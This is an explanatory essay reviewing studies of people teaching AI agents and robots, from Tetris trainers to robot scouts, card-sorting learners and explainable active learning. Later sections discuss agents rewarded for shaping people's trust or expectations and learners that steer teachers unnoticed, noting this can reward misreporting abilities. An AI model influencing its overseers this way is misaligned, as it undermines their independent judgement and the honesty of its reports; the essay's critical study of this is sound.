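If the uncertainty graph did make the agents worse, that needs explaining, since those agents received the most feedback. The researchers first looked at which boards the feedback was about. They used principal component analysis, which condenses many measurements into a few new ones while keeping as much of the variation as possible. The most important new measurement corresponded roughly to the height of the stack and accounted for 45% of the variation between boards. The next accounted for 9.5% and described whether the stack was higher in the middle ("n-shaped") or at the sides ("u-shaped").

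For the first 300 pieces, the three groups gave feedback on similar boards. After that, people with the score graph gave feedback mostly on fairly level boards, while people with the uncertainty graph gave it on a much wider range, including many n-shaped ones. The change began while the agents were still improving, so it didn't happen only because the agents had stopped learning. Within the uncertainty group, trainers who gave more focused feedback had better agents.

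This fits the idea that the graph drew people towards unfamiliar boards, as the researchers intended. But a group that presses more keys will cover more boards even if it chooses them in the same way. Cause and effect could also run in the other direction, because an agent that plays badly produces strange boards that its trainer has to respond to. That would explain why focused feedback was associated with better agents, regardless of the graph's effect.

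Varied feedback also wouldn't necessarily harm learning, since an agent that has learned what to do with an awkward n-shaped stack might be able to recover from one. The 2013 paper describes both the control group's and the uncertainty group's feedback as less selective than the score group's, yet the control agents did better than those from the uncertainty group. Variety alone therefore doesn't explain the gap, and the uncertainty group's feedback would also have to be worse.

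### Simulating a distracted trainer

Li and colleagues tested this possibility with a simulation in the journal article. They assumed that people who saw the uncertainty graph gave honest feedback when they thought a move was good or bad, and sometimes pressed a key at random to lower the bar when they had no opinion.

The researchers took the recorded training of the 16 people in the control group and treated every piece without feedback as a move the trainer was neutral about. They added a random positive or negative signal to each of these pieces with probability ε, then trained a new TAMER agent on the altered record. They tried six values of ε between 0.1 and 0.5, with ten repetitions for each trainer. As ε rose, the agents' uncertainty, as measured by the formula, fell and they played worse. At ε = 0.25, the average uncertainty and the final number of lines were very close to those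 of the real uncertainty group.

Random signals do so much damage because the positive and negative ones average 0, which pulls the agent's predictions toward 0. They cancel out if the agent already predicts a reward of 0 for the move, but trainers often go quiet because they are satisfied. Suppose the agent has learned to predict +0.8 for a good placement and adjusts its estimate by a tenth of each error. A random +1 raises the estimate to 0.82, and a random −1 lowers it to 0.62. The average of the two is 0.72, so random signals gradually erase what the trainer taught.

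In the simulation, pressing at random on a quarter of the silent moves (ε = 0.25) was enough to produce agents about as weak as those in the uncertainty group, but this doesn't show that anyone actually pressed at random. The researchers chose the value of ε that fitted best, and the result they were fitting was very imprecise. A single value matched two different averages, which is some support for the explanation, but it didn't match how uncertainty changed over time. With ε = 0.25, the simulated trainers matched the real ones for the first 400 pieces and then left the agent too uncertain. With ε = 0.5, they matched later training but not the beginning, and the final performance was wrong.

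Li and colleagues conclude that people became more distracted once the agent stopped improving. That is plausible, but the explanation now has a second adjustable number, added after the first failed to fit. The simulated trainers also couldn't react to their agents, because the key presses came from recordings of other games. A real trainer whose random presses had spoiled the agent's play would see the bad moves and might start correcting them.

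Other habits could produce the same result. For example, people might have praised mediocre moves to encourage an agent that looked unsure, or pressed a key too quickly to judge the move properly. Researchers could test this by keeping every key press where it was but using a strong Tetris program's evaluation of the move to set whether the press counted as praise or criticism. If the agents then learned well, the trainers' judgements were at fault; otherwise, the problem was which boards the trainers chose to give feedback on.

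### "You get what you measure"

The researchers explain this result with a saying from the study of organisations, "you get what you measure". If a manager counts lines of code, programmers will probably write more lines, whether or not the software improves. Similarly, trainers who saw the agent's uncertainty would try to lower it, and trainers who saw its score would try to raise it. The score was the only one of the two that the researchers wanted to improve.

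The trainers' behaviour fits this explanation quite well. The uncertainty group pressed keys more often per piece, kept going for longer and brought the bar down. But the fall in the bar isn't separate evidence of what people were trying to do, because under the formula almost any extra feedback lowers it, even feedback given out of boredom or kindness.

The uncertainty bar also responded immediately to every key press, while the score changed only when the agent cleared a line. People tend to enjoy pressing a button that makes something happen, and trainers in the Sophie experiments gave more rewards once they could see that their rewards worked. A bar that dropped after every press but had a meaningless label would help to test whether people were reacting to the movement or to the agent's uncertainty. If they pressed just as often, they would be reacting to the movement.

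Some trainers may have felt obliged to respond. Li and colleagues warn that more feedback helps only if people don't feel forced to judge moves they have no strong opinion about. There is a hint of this in the questionnaire, which 38 people completed. In the uncertainty group, trainers who scored higher on empathy tended to have worse agents (r = −0.73, p = 0.004), and neither of the other groups showed this pattern. Perhaps empathetic people found it harder to ignore an agent that looked unsure.

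I would not put much weight on that correlation. The p-value implies that only about 13 people in the group answered the questionnaire, and the researchers reported 24 correlations, so one or two should fall below 0.05 by chance. If empathy had made people press more often, it should also have correlated with more feedback in that group, but that correlation was not significant (r = 0.23, p = 0.45).

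The crudeness of the uncertainty measure is a separate objection, and it can hold even if the saying is true. If the bar had fallen only when the trainer gave correct and consistent feedback, people who tried to lower it would have been teaching well. The experiment compared a poor measure of uncertainty with a good measure of success, so we can conclude little from it about displays of uncertainty in general.

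I think people probably responded to the number on the screen, since the difference in how they trained is hard to explain otherwise. I am much less sure that they were trying to optimise it, and even less sure that this made the agents worse.

### Adding a leaderboard

The same researchers later tested displays that compared trainers with one another. Li, Hung and colleagues (2014), in *Leveraging Social Networks to Motivate Humans to Train Agents*, had 85 people train Tetris agents through Facebook. One group served as a control, and a second saw the score graph. A third group also saw a leaderboard that ranked their agent against those of their friends and all other users. A fourth group saw the leaderboard and received Facebook notifications about their ranking when they were not using the app.

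People with the leaderboard trained for longer, gave feedback on more moves and ended up with better agents. Those who moved the mouse over its tabs more often, a rough measure of how much they looked at it, also tended to have better agents (r = 0.72 with the leaderboard alone and r = 0.67 with notifications as well). But people who train for longer have more chances to move the mouse there, and those with good agents have more reason to check their rank.

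The notifications raised the average training time further but lowered the median, so they seem to have worked on a few very keen people. They did not improve the agents further. In *Learning from Human Reward Benefits from Socio-competitive Feedback*, Li, Hung and colleagues suggest that some trainers were teaching a more complex behaviour that suited a different measure of performance. *Social interaction for efficient agent learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2017), a later analysis of the 85 trainers, develops this explanation. The leaderboard showed both the agents' performance and a score, and agents whose trainers had responded to the social displays could do better when judged by a scoring system that the trainers might have been trying to maximise.

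In ordinary Tetris, clearing four lines with one piece earns more points than clearing them one at a time, so a trainer who wants points may teach the agent to build a tall stack and wait. That strategy could produce a worse result if the researchers are counting lines. I am guessing at the details, but if something like this happened, it supports "you get what you measure" better than the original experiment does, because people would have pursued one number on the screen at the expense of another. But the researchers reached this explanation after seeing the results. They also changed their account of the notifications, which the 2017 article concludes did improve the agents' learning.

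A much larger experiment found smaller effects. In Li, Hung and Whiteson's *A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward* (2015), 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam, 352 of them children, trained an agent to play a version of Super Mario. Everyone could see the agent's past and current performance. Some could also see the scores and ranks of the other people in their group, usually relatives or friends training in the same room.

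The competitive display led to slightly more feedback (p = 0.05), with an effect size of 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the maximum). The effect on the agents' play was 0.04 and not statistically significant (p = 0.30). The researchers present these results as large-scale support for their earlier findings. I think the results more strongly suggest that competition makes little difference to what an agent learns, at least with museum visitors and a different game. The experiment also couldn't test whether the original score graph helps, because everyone saw the agent's performance.

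### Showing a robot's uncertainty by touch

More recent work with robots has used better measures of uncertainty. *Wrapped Haptic Display for Communicating Physical Robot Learning* (2021) describes an experiment in which people taught a robot arm by guiding it through a task by hand. The researchers had trained the arm on five expert demonstrations of each task that left out either the first or the last part. They therefore knew where the arm needed help, and its uncertainty could reflect a real gap in its training.

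Participants gave two demonstrations while a display showed how uncertain the robot arm was at its current position. Everyone tried three displays: a computer screen, an inflatable pad on the table and an inflatable sleeve around the robot arm. The pressure in the pad and sleeve rose from 1 psi when the arm was certain to 3 psi when it was completely uncertain. With the sleeve, people could feel where the arm needed help without looking away from the task.

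In *Wrapping Haptic Displays Around Robot Arms to Communicate Learning* (2022), Alvarez Valdivia, Habibian and colleagues report that people taught faster and gave better demonstrations with the sleeve than with the screen. They then built a version with three rings, which could show uncertainty about three features of a task at once. People did better when the rings were grouped where they already held the arm than when the rings were spread along it.

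All three displays in the 2021 experiment showed uncertainty, so the experiment compared ways of showing uncertainty but did not test whether showing it helps. Some evidence on that question comes from 2020 experiments by Sena and Howard, cited by Habibian and colleagues, in which telling people when, where and how to give demonstrations reduced their mental effort and made their teaching more focused. Habibian and colleagues also describe theoretical work suggesting that a robot should first collect whatever demonstrations people choose to give, and only then ask about the parts that remain uncertain. The Tetris graph, however, started showing uncertainty after three pieces of feedback, when almost every board was unfamiliar.

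A demonstration is also harder to give thoughtlessly than a key press. Someone who guides the robot arm through the missing part of a task has to show it some way of doing that part, while a Tetris trainer could lower the uncertainty bar with key presses that conveyed nothing. This may be why displays of uncertainty look more promising with robots.

However, the sleeve experiment measured the quality of a demonstration by how much it reduced the robot's uncertainty, the same number shown on the display. By that standard, the Tetris graph would have been a success. Li and colleagues could suspect a problem only because they also had each agent play 20 games on its own. A similar test for the robot would have it perform the missing part of the task without help after each person's demonstrations.

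## Learners that tell their teacher what they have understood

The uncertainty bar in the Tetris experiment showed trainers how unfamiliar a board was, but not what the agent had inferred about their goals. If a robot displays its current guess about a person's goal, the person can correct the guess before it causes a mistake. A more elaborate learner also estimates what the person believes it has learned, and sends a message when that belief looks wrong.

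### Three scouts and a commander

Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, built a game in which a person commands three robot scouts that must cross a map of 20 by 20 tiles. The scouts can see what a tile holds only when one of them gets close. They can pursue four goals: saving time, exploring tiles, collecting gold and investigating devices that may be bombs. The goals compete, since a detour for gold takes time. Before the game, the researchers gave each commander a mission that weighted the four goals with percentages adding up to 100%. In some missions one goal dominated, and in another every goal except collecting gold mattered. The scouts had to infer the percentages.

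Each round of the game had four steps:

1. The scouts work out the best team plan under their current estimate of the percentages, and each scout proposes its part of the plan.
2. In some versions of the game, they also explain the proposals.
3. The commander accepts or rejects each proposal, which makes eight possible answers.
4. The scouts update their estimate. A scout follows its proposal if the commander accepted it, and otherwise makes a new plan from the new estimate without asking again.

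The researchers allowed only one set of proposals per round, because a commander who could keep rejecting routes until the right one came up would in effect be controlling the scouts directly.

Many learning systems ask whichever question would teach them most. Yuan and colleagues rejected this approach because the most informative proposal is usually the one the scouts are least sure about, and making it would make them look unreliable. The scouts instead propose the route that is best under their current estimate, which also shows the commander what that estimate is. If all three scouts ignore the bombs on a mission about bombs, the commander can see that they have misunderstood.

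### Two readings of one answer

The scouts start with a weight of 0.25 for each goal and take two kinds of information from every answer. The first is its literal meaning: people tend to accept proposals that serve their goals. The scouts predict acceptance with this formula:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β₁ × θ·d))

Here θ is the list of estimated weights, *d* is how much the team gains or loses on each goal by including the proposed route, and β₁ describes how consistently the commander follows the mission.

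The second kind of information comes from the answers the commander did not give. Yuan and colleagues compare this to someone who says they like warm coffee. The listener infers "not hot", because otherwise the speaker would have said "hot". The scouts assume that the commander is trying to teach them and picks the answer that will move their estimate closest to the truth. They therefore work out where every possible answer would have moved it, and favour weights that make the actual answer the best choice. The full update is:

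new θ = old θ + η × g + 2 × β₂ × η² × (g − average g)

Here *g* is the change that the literal reading calls for, and η is a step size. The average covers all possible answers, each weighted by how likely a commander who wants to teach would be to give it. β₂ describes how reliably such a commander picks the most helpful answer.

Suppose there is only one scout, and take the invented values β₁ = 1, β₂ = 2 and η = 0.2. The scout proposes a detour that gains one unit of resources but adds one unit of time. With equal weights, the gain and the delay cancel out, so the scout predicts a 50% chance of acceptance. The commander rejects the detour. Under the literal reading, *g* is +0.5 for time and −0.5 for resources, so each weight moves by 0.1.

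An acceptance would have moved them by 0.1 in the opposite direction. The scout doesn't know the true weights, so it uses the result of the literal reading instead and calculates that a teaching commander would have rejected the detour 54% of the time. The average *g* for time is then 0.54 × 0.5 − 0.46 × 0.5 = 0.04, and the last part of the formula adds 0.16 × (0.5 − 0.04), or about 0.07.

| Estimated weight | Time | Exploration | Resources | Bombs |
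|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After the literal reading | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| After both readings | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.25 |

If the scout considered the same detour again, it would now predict a 41% chance of acceptance. When there are two possible answers, the second reading just pushes the estimate further in the same direction. With three scouts, there are eight answers to compare.

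The second reading makes sense only if the commander knows roughly what the scouts currently believe. A commander who wrongly thinks they already care about time has no reason to teach them about it, and the scouts will then treat an answer as a lesson when it wasn't meant as one. Explanations could help by giving the commander a more accurate picture of the scouts' beliefs.

### What the explanations changed

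To test this, the researchers randomly assigned students to three groups. The proposal-only group saw each route without a reason for it. The brief-explanation group also saw one sentence about the route's main benefit, for example that it was among the fastest available. The full-explanation group saw the route's costs and benefits, and how the scouts' estimated weights were changing. The scouts learned the same way in all three groups.

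The main measure was a rank correlation between the scouts' ordering of the four goals and the true ordering. It is 1 if the orderings match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

| Group (45 people each) | Scouts' estimate against the true values | Did people get better at judging the scouts' estimate? | Average playing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal only | 0.2 | No (p = 0.776) | 20.8 minutes |
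| Brief explanation | 0.4 | Yes (p = 0.002) | 22.5 minutes |
| Full explanation | 0.5 | Yes (p = 0.007) | 32.3 minutes |

Both kinds of explanation helped the scouts learn. The difference from the proposal-only group appeared within the first quarter of the game and lasted until the end. Leaving ties aside, correlations of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 mean that the scouts ordered 60%, 70% and 75% of the pairs of goals correctly. Even with full explanations, they got about one pair in four wrong. The researchers left it to future work to determine whether better estimates led to better missions.

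After removing people who failed an attention check, the researchers had 148 participants. They then dropped 13 of them whose results were unusually high or low, seven of whom came from the full-explanation group. Excluding people because of the outcome under study can make differences between groups look clearer than they are, although these differences were large (p < 0.001 at every stage tested).

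Explanations that improved the interaction did not always improve people's view of the robots. Throughout the second half of the game, commanders given full explanations understood the scouts' estimate better than those given brief ones, but their scouts learned no more. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the commanders may have had no attention to spare for the extra detail, or may have been able to find the best of eight answers without it. Their better understanding is unsurprising, since the full explanations described the weights that the commanders then had to estimate.

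Trust did not differ between the groups. The scouts always reached their destination in the end, so people may have had little reason to doubt them, with or without explanations.

A designer who only wanted to train the scouts would choose the brief explanations, which achieved about as much as the full ones and took ten minutes less. An overseer who has to notice when the scouts have misunderstood the mission might prefer the full explanations.

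The explanations may also have worked partly by making the scouts' assumption about the commander more accurate. The second reading assumes that the commander knows the current estimate, but people in the proposal-only group judged it no better at the end than at the beginning. Researchers could test this idea by running the recorded answers through a learner that uses only the literal reading. If the gap between the groups shrank, the assumption would explain part of it.

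### Questions that show what a robot has learned

The scouts' proposals were questions to the commander, but they also revealed what the scouts believed. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021) studied this double role in *Here's What I've Learned*. In their example, a robot arm learning to put away dishes already knows that it should stack them, but not how high to carry them. It shows a person two movements and asks which is better. The question that teaches it most might compare a low movement that stacks the dishes with a high one that leaves them scattered. The answer tells the robot how high to carry the dishes, but the person is left thinking that it still doesn't know to stack them.

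To avoid this, the researchers gave the robot a model of how people interpret its questions. It summarises what the robot has learned as *z*, the average and the spread of each feature in the behaviour it would now produce. It then assumes that people expect questions to resemble that behaviour:

P(question | z) ∝ exp(−(distance between the question and z)²)

In the researchers' example, the robot's stacking error has an average and spread of 0, and its carrying height has an average of 0.5 and a spread of 0.3. If both movements in a question stack the dishes without error, carrying them at heights of 0.2 and 0.8, their averages and spreads match *z* exactly, so the distance is 0 and the expression equals 1. If the higher movement instead has a stacking error of 1, the average error and its spread both become 0.5. The squared distance is then 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 and the expression drops to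 0.61, so this question is worse evidence of what the robot knows.

The robot chooses the question with the highest total of two scores: how much it expects to learn from the answer, and how much probability the person would then give to its true state. As it learns, the first score shrinks towards 0, so it chooses later questions mostly to show the person what it knows.

In one experiment, ten people taught a real robot arm to sort cups, but the researchers had secretly prevented it from learning which cup to pick up. When the robot asked only the most informative questions, people were unsure about everything, including what it had learned. With the combined method, they correctly identified what it hadn't learned. The same people also taught the arm to stack dishes, and could stop teaching and deploy it whenever they thought it was ready. The arm was usually ready after two to four questions.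 When it asked only informative questions, people answered all twelve without deploying it, but with the combined method they deployed it after about six.

Deciding when a robot is ready is part of overseeing it, so this measure is more relevant than trust. The experiment shows that questions that reveal what a robot has learned can stop people from holding back a competent one, though the sample was tiny. Every robot in the stacking task was able to learn what it needed, so the experiment didn't test whether such questions also stop people from deploying a robot that has confidently learned the wrong thing.

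### What the teacher thinks the learner knows

Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2025), in *Second-order Theory of Mind for Human Teachers and Robot Learners*, describe how a learner's remarks can waste a teacher's time. If a robot states flatly that red cards belong in pile 1, the teacher may think it is certain when it isn't. If it keeps repeating a remark, or comments on pile 3 while the teacher is working on pile 1, the teacher may conclude that the robot is confused and reteach what it already understands.

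Theory of mind is the ability to infer what someone believes or wants from what they do. Second-order theory of mind concerns beliefs about beliefs. In teaching, a zeroth-order learner has beliefs only about the task, while a second-order learner also has beliefs about what its teacher thinks it has learned. These beliefs are probabilities, such as a 70% chance that the rule is about colour.

By this definition, Yuan and colleagues' scouts have a limited second-order theory of mind, because they consider how a commander who knows their estimate would answer, but they assume that the commander knows it. The learner in *What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) tries to work out when its teacher is wrong about what it has understood.

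The teacher in their study sorts cards into two bins according to a secret rule. Cards differ in colour, fill, number and shape, and the learner has to find out which feature matters and which of its values go in which bin. If the rule puts red cards in bin 1 and blue cards in bin 2, cards of the third colour, green, can go in either. Each feature has three possible values, so there are 24 such rules.

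This is harder to teach than it sounds. Suppose the teacher puts a red card in bin 1. That eliminates the eight rules that would have sent the card to bin 2 and leaves 16. A second red card in bin 1 that differs from the first in fill, number and shape leaves 10, and a third that differs from both leaves only the four colour rules that still fit. More red cards in bin 1 won't eliminate any of these. Adding blue cards in bin 2 leaves three rules, and no further red or blue cards will reduce that number. The teacher also has to put a green card in each bin, although the rule doesn't mention green.

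Callaghan and colleagues expected two habits of thought to interfere. The *representativeness heuristic* leads people to judge how well something fits by how similar it is to what they have in mind, so they keep playing red and blue cards and neglect the others. *Confirmation bias* leads people to look for what they already expect, so a teacher with a rule about red cards waits for the learner to mention red cards and gives little weight to a comment about diamonds.

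The learner keeps several models of the teacher, some with these habits and some without. After each card, it raises the probability of the models that predicted the card. It uses the likeliest models to calculate what the teacher probably thinks it knows, then compares this with what it actually knows. The mathematical framework, called an Interactive Partially Observable Markov Decision Process, includes the other person's beliefs in the hidden state of the world. Planning ahead in this framework takes a lot of computation, so the researchers used it only to track beliefs.

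### What the learner says and when

The learner can produce two kinds of statement. A *confidence statement* starts with "I know", "I think" or "I'm unsure if", followed by a claim about the rule, for example that the class (the feature that matters) is shape. The learner chooses a claim that it would benefit a lot from confirming or ruling out. An *understanding statement* starts with "It seems like you want me to know", followed by the point the teacher is probably trying to make. The learner adds one only when its own beliefs differ enough from what the teacher seems to think it believes.

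The researchers first tried this on simulated teachers whose rule was to sort by shape, with diamonds in bin 1 and ovals in bin 2. The table paraphrases the messages to a teacher with the habits described above.

| Step | Zeroth-order learner | Second-order learner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsure if the class is colour | Unsure if the class is colour |
| 5 | Thinks the class is shape | You seem to mean shape, but colour is still possible |
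| 7 | Thinks the class is shape | You seem to mean shape, but fill is still possible |
| 23 | Thinks bin 1 is for diamonds | You seem to mean diamonds for bin 1, but squiggles are still possible |

At steps 5 and 7, the zeroth-order learner gives the teacher no hint about which card to play next. The second-order learner acknowledges the point about shape and says what it still needs to rule out.

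### Did people teach better?

Callaghan and colleagues recruited 35 people and analysed the data from 30, after removing three who had not understood the task and two whose software failed. Each participant taught the second-order learner and two zeroth-order learners, in varying orders. The zeroth-order learners sometimes gave two confidence statements at once, so that they would not provide less information than the second-order learner. One gave its double statements whenever the second-order model would have done so, and the other gave them at random moments. Participants earned a bonus of up to a dollar for ending the session as soon as the learner knew the rule.

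The researchers scored each card by how much it taught the learner, as a share of what the best available card would have taught. After two-statement messages, people chose more informative cards with the second-order learner than with the well-timed zeroth-order one (p < 0.0025) or the random one (p < 0.003). The comparison with the random learner left out the earliest cards, because that learner could send two-statement messages at the start, when almost any card is informative. Timing seemed to help as well, since people taught both well-timed learners better than the random one after single statements.

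People also rated the second-order learner's messages as more useful, at 3.62 on average against 3.14 for each of the other two. But they were no more confident that it was learning or had learned the rule, they spent no less time choosing cards, and their sessions were no shorter. They may have needed fewer cards to finish, but the difference across the three learners was only marginally significant (p < 0.082).

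People were less likely to try to end a session before the learner knew the rule when they taught the second-order learner, but the evidence was again marginal (p < 0.1 overall). This measure is the most relevant to oversight because an overseer who makes the same mistake approves an agent that isn't ready.

It is also unclear how much the learner's model of the teacher contributed. A message that fill is still possible tells the teacher what to rule out, but a zeroth-order learner could also name its leading alternative without modelling the teacher. A fourth learner that always named its leading alternative would have shown whether modelling the teacher adds anything beyond well-timed, well-chosen messages.

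### Understanding a learner and teaching it

The scouts describe their estimate all the time and leave the commander to spot errors, while Callaghan and colleagues' card learner adds its understanding statements only when it detects a possible error. Constant reporting takes more of the person's time, as the extra ten minutes with full explanations suggest. With selective reporting, the person hears about a misunderstanding only if the learner's model of them is good enough to detect it, so a teacher with a habit the model doesn't cover may get no warning.

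In both studies, how well people understood the learner was only loosely related to how well they taught it. Commanders with full explanations understood the scouts better but didn't teach them more, and people taught the card learner better without feeling surer of what it knew. *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in simulations, where a simulated person estimates the robot's beliefs and uses that estimate to choose helpful actions. The most rational simulated person reached an accurate estimate fastest, but the robot ended up less sure of that person's true values than it did with a somewhat less rational one. The researchers conclude that agreeing about what the robot believes is necessary but not sufficient for the robot to learn the person's values. The person also has to act in a way that distinguishes the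 true values from the alternatives, as the green cards do in the sorting game.

### The case for steering the teacher

Callaghan and colleagues write that the card learner's understanding statements should "nudge" teachers out of biased choices. This aim is reasonable, because the teacher wants the learner to find the rule and the learner has information about its own gaps that the teacher lacks. Novices often teach badly, and guidance can improve their teaching a great deal. In *Training People to Reward Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025) guided novices in how to demonstrate a movement to a robot. The robot's learning improved by 89% on that skill and by 70% on skills the novices had not practised, so the novices seem to have learned something general about teaching.

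*Coadaptive Value Alignment* (Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea much further, proposing agents that model a person's trust, expectations and satisfaction, and choose actions partly to change them. A robot that detected a loss of trust might slow down or explain its movements to repair the relationship. The agent receives one reward for progress on the task and another for the person's state of mind, so it can raise its reward by changing how the person feels.

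Tsoi and colleagues recognise that an agent able to influence someone for the better can use the same means to influence them for the worse, a danger they call *influential inseparability*. They reply that agents affect people's beliefs whether or not anyone designs them to, and that designers can limit only an influence they have modelled. They suggest, for example, capping how fast an agent may change a person's trust, or penalising it for reducing the person's autonomy.

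The first part of this reply is convincing, because Sophie's random exploration and the arm's badly chosen questions both gave people false impressions that nobody had intended. But the proposal says the reward for the person's state of mind might favour accurate expectations, high trust or pleasant surprise, depending on the setting, as if these goals were similar. Suppose a robot succeeds 70% of the time. If it is rewarded for accurate expectations, it does best when the person expects 70%. If it is rewarded for trust, it does better when the person expects 90%, and if it is rewarded for surprise, it does better when the person expects 50%. Only the first reward gives it a reason to report its abilities honestly.

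The card learner is much easier to defend on this point because it tries to make the teacher's picture of its beliefs more accurate. Habibian and colleagues' robot has the same aim. The scouts are a mixed case because they report their real estimate, but the program that words their explanations also adapts to the commander's stated satisfaction. That is a mild form of training reports for approval, which can have worse effects in language models.

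There is little evidence so far for the wider proposal. Tsoi and colleagues report a small case study in which students drove a robot competently or incompetently, as instructed, and observers who did not know the instructions mostly noticed the difference (a correlation of 0.69). This shows that people can judge a robot's competence from its behaviour, but leaves open whether a robot can usefully manage their judgement.

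### Influence that the teacher does not notice

Callaghan and colleagues say that people taught the second-order learner better but "aren't necessarily aware it's happening". They infer this because participants chose better cards with no clear change in confidence, and because many wrote that the learners were equally easy to teach or impossible to tell apart. But participants did find the second-order learner's messages more useful, so they noticed some difference. They were also most confident that they understood what the learner knew when teaching the second-order learner, and a study of 30 people could easily miss a real difference of that size. Asking people why they chose each card would have tested their awareness more directly.

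If the remark is right, one objection is that people who teach or oversee an agent are supposed to bring their own judgement. If the agent changes that judgement without their noticing, their feedback partly repeats what the agent already believed, and they can't correct for the influence.

Common definitions of manipulation give this objection some support. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), experts often define manipulation as influencing someone towards a goal without their full awareness, and contrast it with honest arguments that lead people to beliefs they truly endorse. The report adds that researchers disagree about how to distinguish the two. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) says manipulation often hides the influencer's intentions or exploits weaknesses to bypass careful thought.

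By these standards the card learner is not a clear case. Its messages are visible and accurate, and they counter a bias instead of exploiting one. They also reveal part of its model, since "It seems like you want me to know" is openly a guess about the teacher. But they don't reveal that the learner has classed the teacher as biased, or that they are meant to change the next card. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues that hidden influence is a poor test because it condemns some harmless influence and misses some open manipulation. The test also encourages people to make potential victims responsible for spotting manipulation, when regulating the manipulator would make more sense.

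The objection about independence still applies even if the learner's guidance isn't called "manipulation". The card learner chooses among 24 rules, which in the study always included the right one. Suppose a teacher wanted a rule outside the list, such as putting red cards in bin 1 only if they are striped. The learner's suggestions would still test only its 24 rules, and a teacher who followed them might never play the card that exposed the problem. A teacher working alone would waste more cards but might play that one. Guidance makes teaching more efficient when the right rule is among those the learner considers, but some of the errors that matter most to an overseer occur when it isn't.

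It also matters whether the right answer is fixed in advance. The commanders had their percentages on the screen and the card teachers had a rule, so no message could change what they were trying to teach, and the researchers could measure whether a message's influence had helped. Real preferences are less stable. One of the ten people deciding when to deploy the dish-stacking arm changed their preferences several times, so the researchers could not say when the robot was ready. If a robot keeps mentioning how much time its routes save, a person with no firm view may start to care more about time. The robot's estimate of the person's values would then be right only because its messages had changed those values.

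One remedy is to tell people what the messages are for. A checklist in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) includes informing users when a system's outputs are meant to influence their decisions. For the card learner, a sentence at the start of the session would be enough. The messages would probably still work, since the information in them is useful, and comparing informed with uninformed teachers would test this. A system can also ask people what they intend instead of guessing. In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (2025), 150 people taught a virtual robot to solve a puzzle and had to state their intention at every step. One group received feedback that took the stated intention into account.

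*Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025) sets out a way to test whether teachers have come to depend on a robot's guidance, which disclosure doesn't show. People teach the robot with its guidance and then without it, including on a similar task for which they never had guidance. If they keep teaching well, they have learned something they can use to judge the next robot. If their teaching gets worse again, they were relying on the guidance and will struggle to notice when a learner guides them badly.

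## Explanations shown to people who label data

The teacher chose the cards for Callaghan and colleagues' card learner, but many other systems select their own examples. Someone building a spam filter may have a million emails and time to label only a few hundred. In *active learning*, the model selects the unlabelled example whose label it predicts with the least confidence, a person labels it, and the model retrains and selects another. Lopes and Montesano (2014), in *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, explain that such a system needs fewer labels because it requests only data that might change its current hypothesis.

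A common measure of uncertainty is entropy. If the model gives one of two answers a probability of p, the entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This equals 1 when p is 0.5 and 0.47 when p is 0.9. With two possible answers, the model therefore selects for labeling the example whose probability is closest to 0.5.

Active learning theory usually treats the person labeling data as an oracle whose answers are consistent and unbiased. Lopes and Montesano point out that real people's labels are often inconsistent and biased. Active learning can make this worse, because an example that is hard for the model to classify may well be hard for a person too.

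In the basic version of labelling, the person sees only the example. *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning* (2020) describes a version in which the model also shows its guess and the features that most influenced it. These explanations can reveal faulty reasoning, but they can also cause *anchoring*, where a judgement someone has already seen pulls their own judgement towards it.

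### Judging incomes with the model's help

Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, tested both possibilities with 36 people recruited online. Participants read profiles from US census data, which listed details such as age, job and marital status, and judged whether each person earned more than $80,000 a year. Twelve participants saw only the profile, twelve also saw the model's guess, and twelve saw both plus a bar chart of the reasons for the guess. Everyone had first practised on 20 profiles, learning the right answer after each one, and the researchers used their practice scores to measure how well they knew the task.

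Each participant gave 20 labels to an early model and 20 to a late one, and each model retrained after every label. The early model had seen two labelled profiles and was right 50–55% of the time. The late model had also learned from 200 more profiles with correct labels supplied by the researchers.

The model was a logistic regression, which adds up a score and converts it into a probability:

score = base chance + sum of (feature value × weight)

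P(above $80,000) = 1 / (1 + exp(−score))

Each bar in the chart showed one term of the score. Suppose the base chance is −1.2, which reflects how few people earn that much, and the profile gets +0.8 for an executive job and +0.7 for being married. The score is 0.3, so the model guesses "above" with a probability of only 57%, even though the chart has two long bars in favour of that guess. This will happen often in active learning, because the model picks the profiles for which the terms nearly cancel out. Some participants found the chart confusing, and one objected that "literally all of the information points to earning more than 80,000" when the base chance had led the model to guess "below".

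| What people saw | Correct labels, early / late model | Labels matching the model's guess, early / late model |
|---|---|---|
| Profile only | 66.7% / 54.2% | 55.0% / 47.9% |
| Profile and guess | 62.1% / 58.8% | 58.3% / 55.8% |
| Profile, guess and reasons | 63.3% / 55.0% | 62.9% / 60.0% |

People agreed with the model more often when they saw its guess, and more often still when they saw its reasons. Their labels did not become consistently more accurate. Late in training, the model's questions were harder, and people answered them only a little better than chance.

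Results differed between participants in ways the averages don't show. Among people who had done well in practice, labels were more accurate when the model's guess came with reasons than when it came alone, but among those who had done badly, they were less accurate (p = 0.03 for the interaction). When the weaker participants agreed with the model, they were also wrong more often if they had seen its reasons (p = 0.05). Ghai and colleagues conclude that the explanations anchored people who knew too little to spot a bad reason, although they had expected these people to benefit most.

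That interpretation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. With twelve people per group, splitting participants into stronger and weaker halves leaves about six people in each half of a group. The researchers also started with several possible interactions and dropped the insignificant ones, which tends to make the remaining p-values too small.

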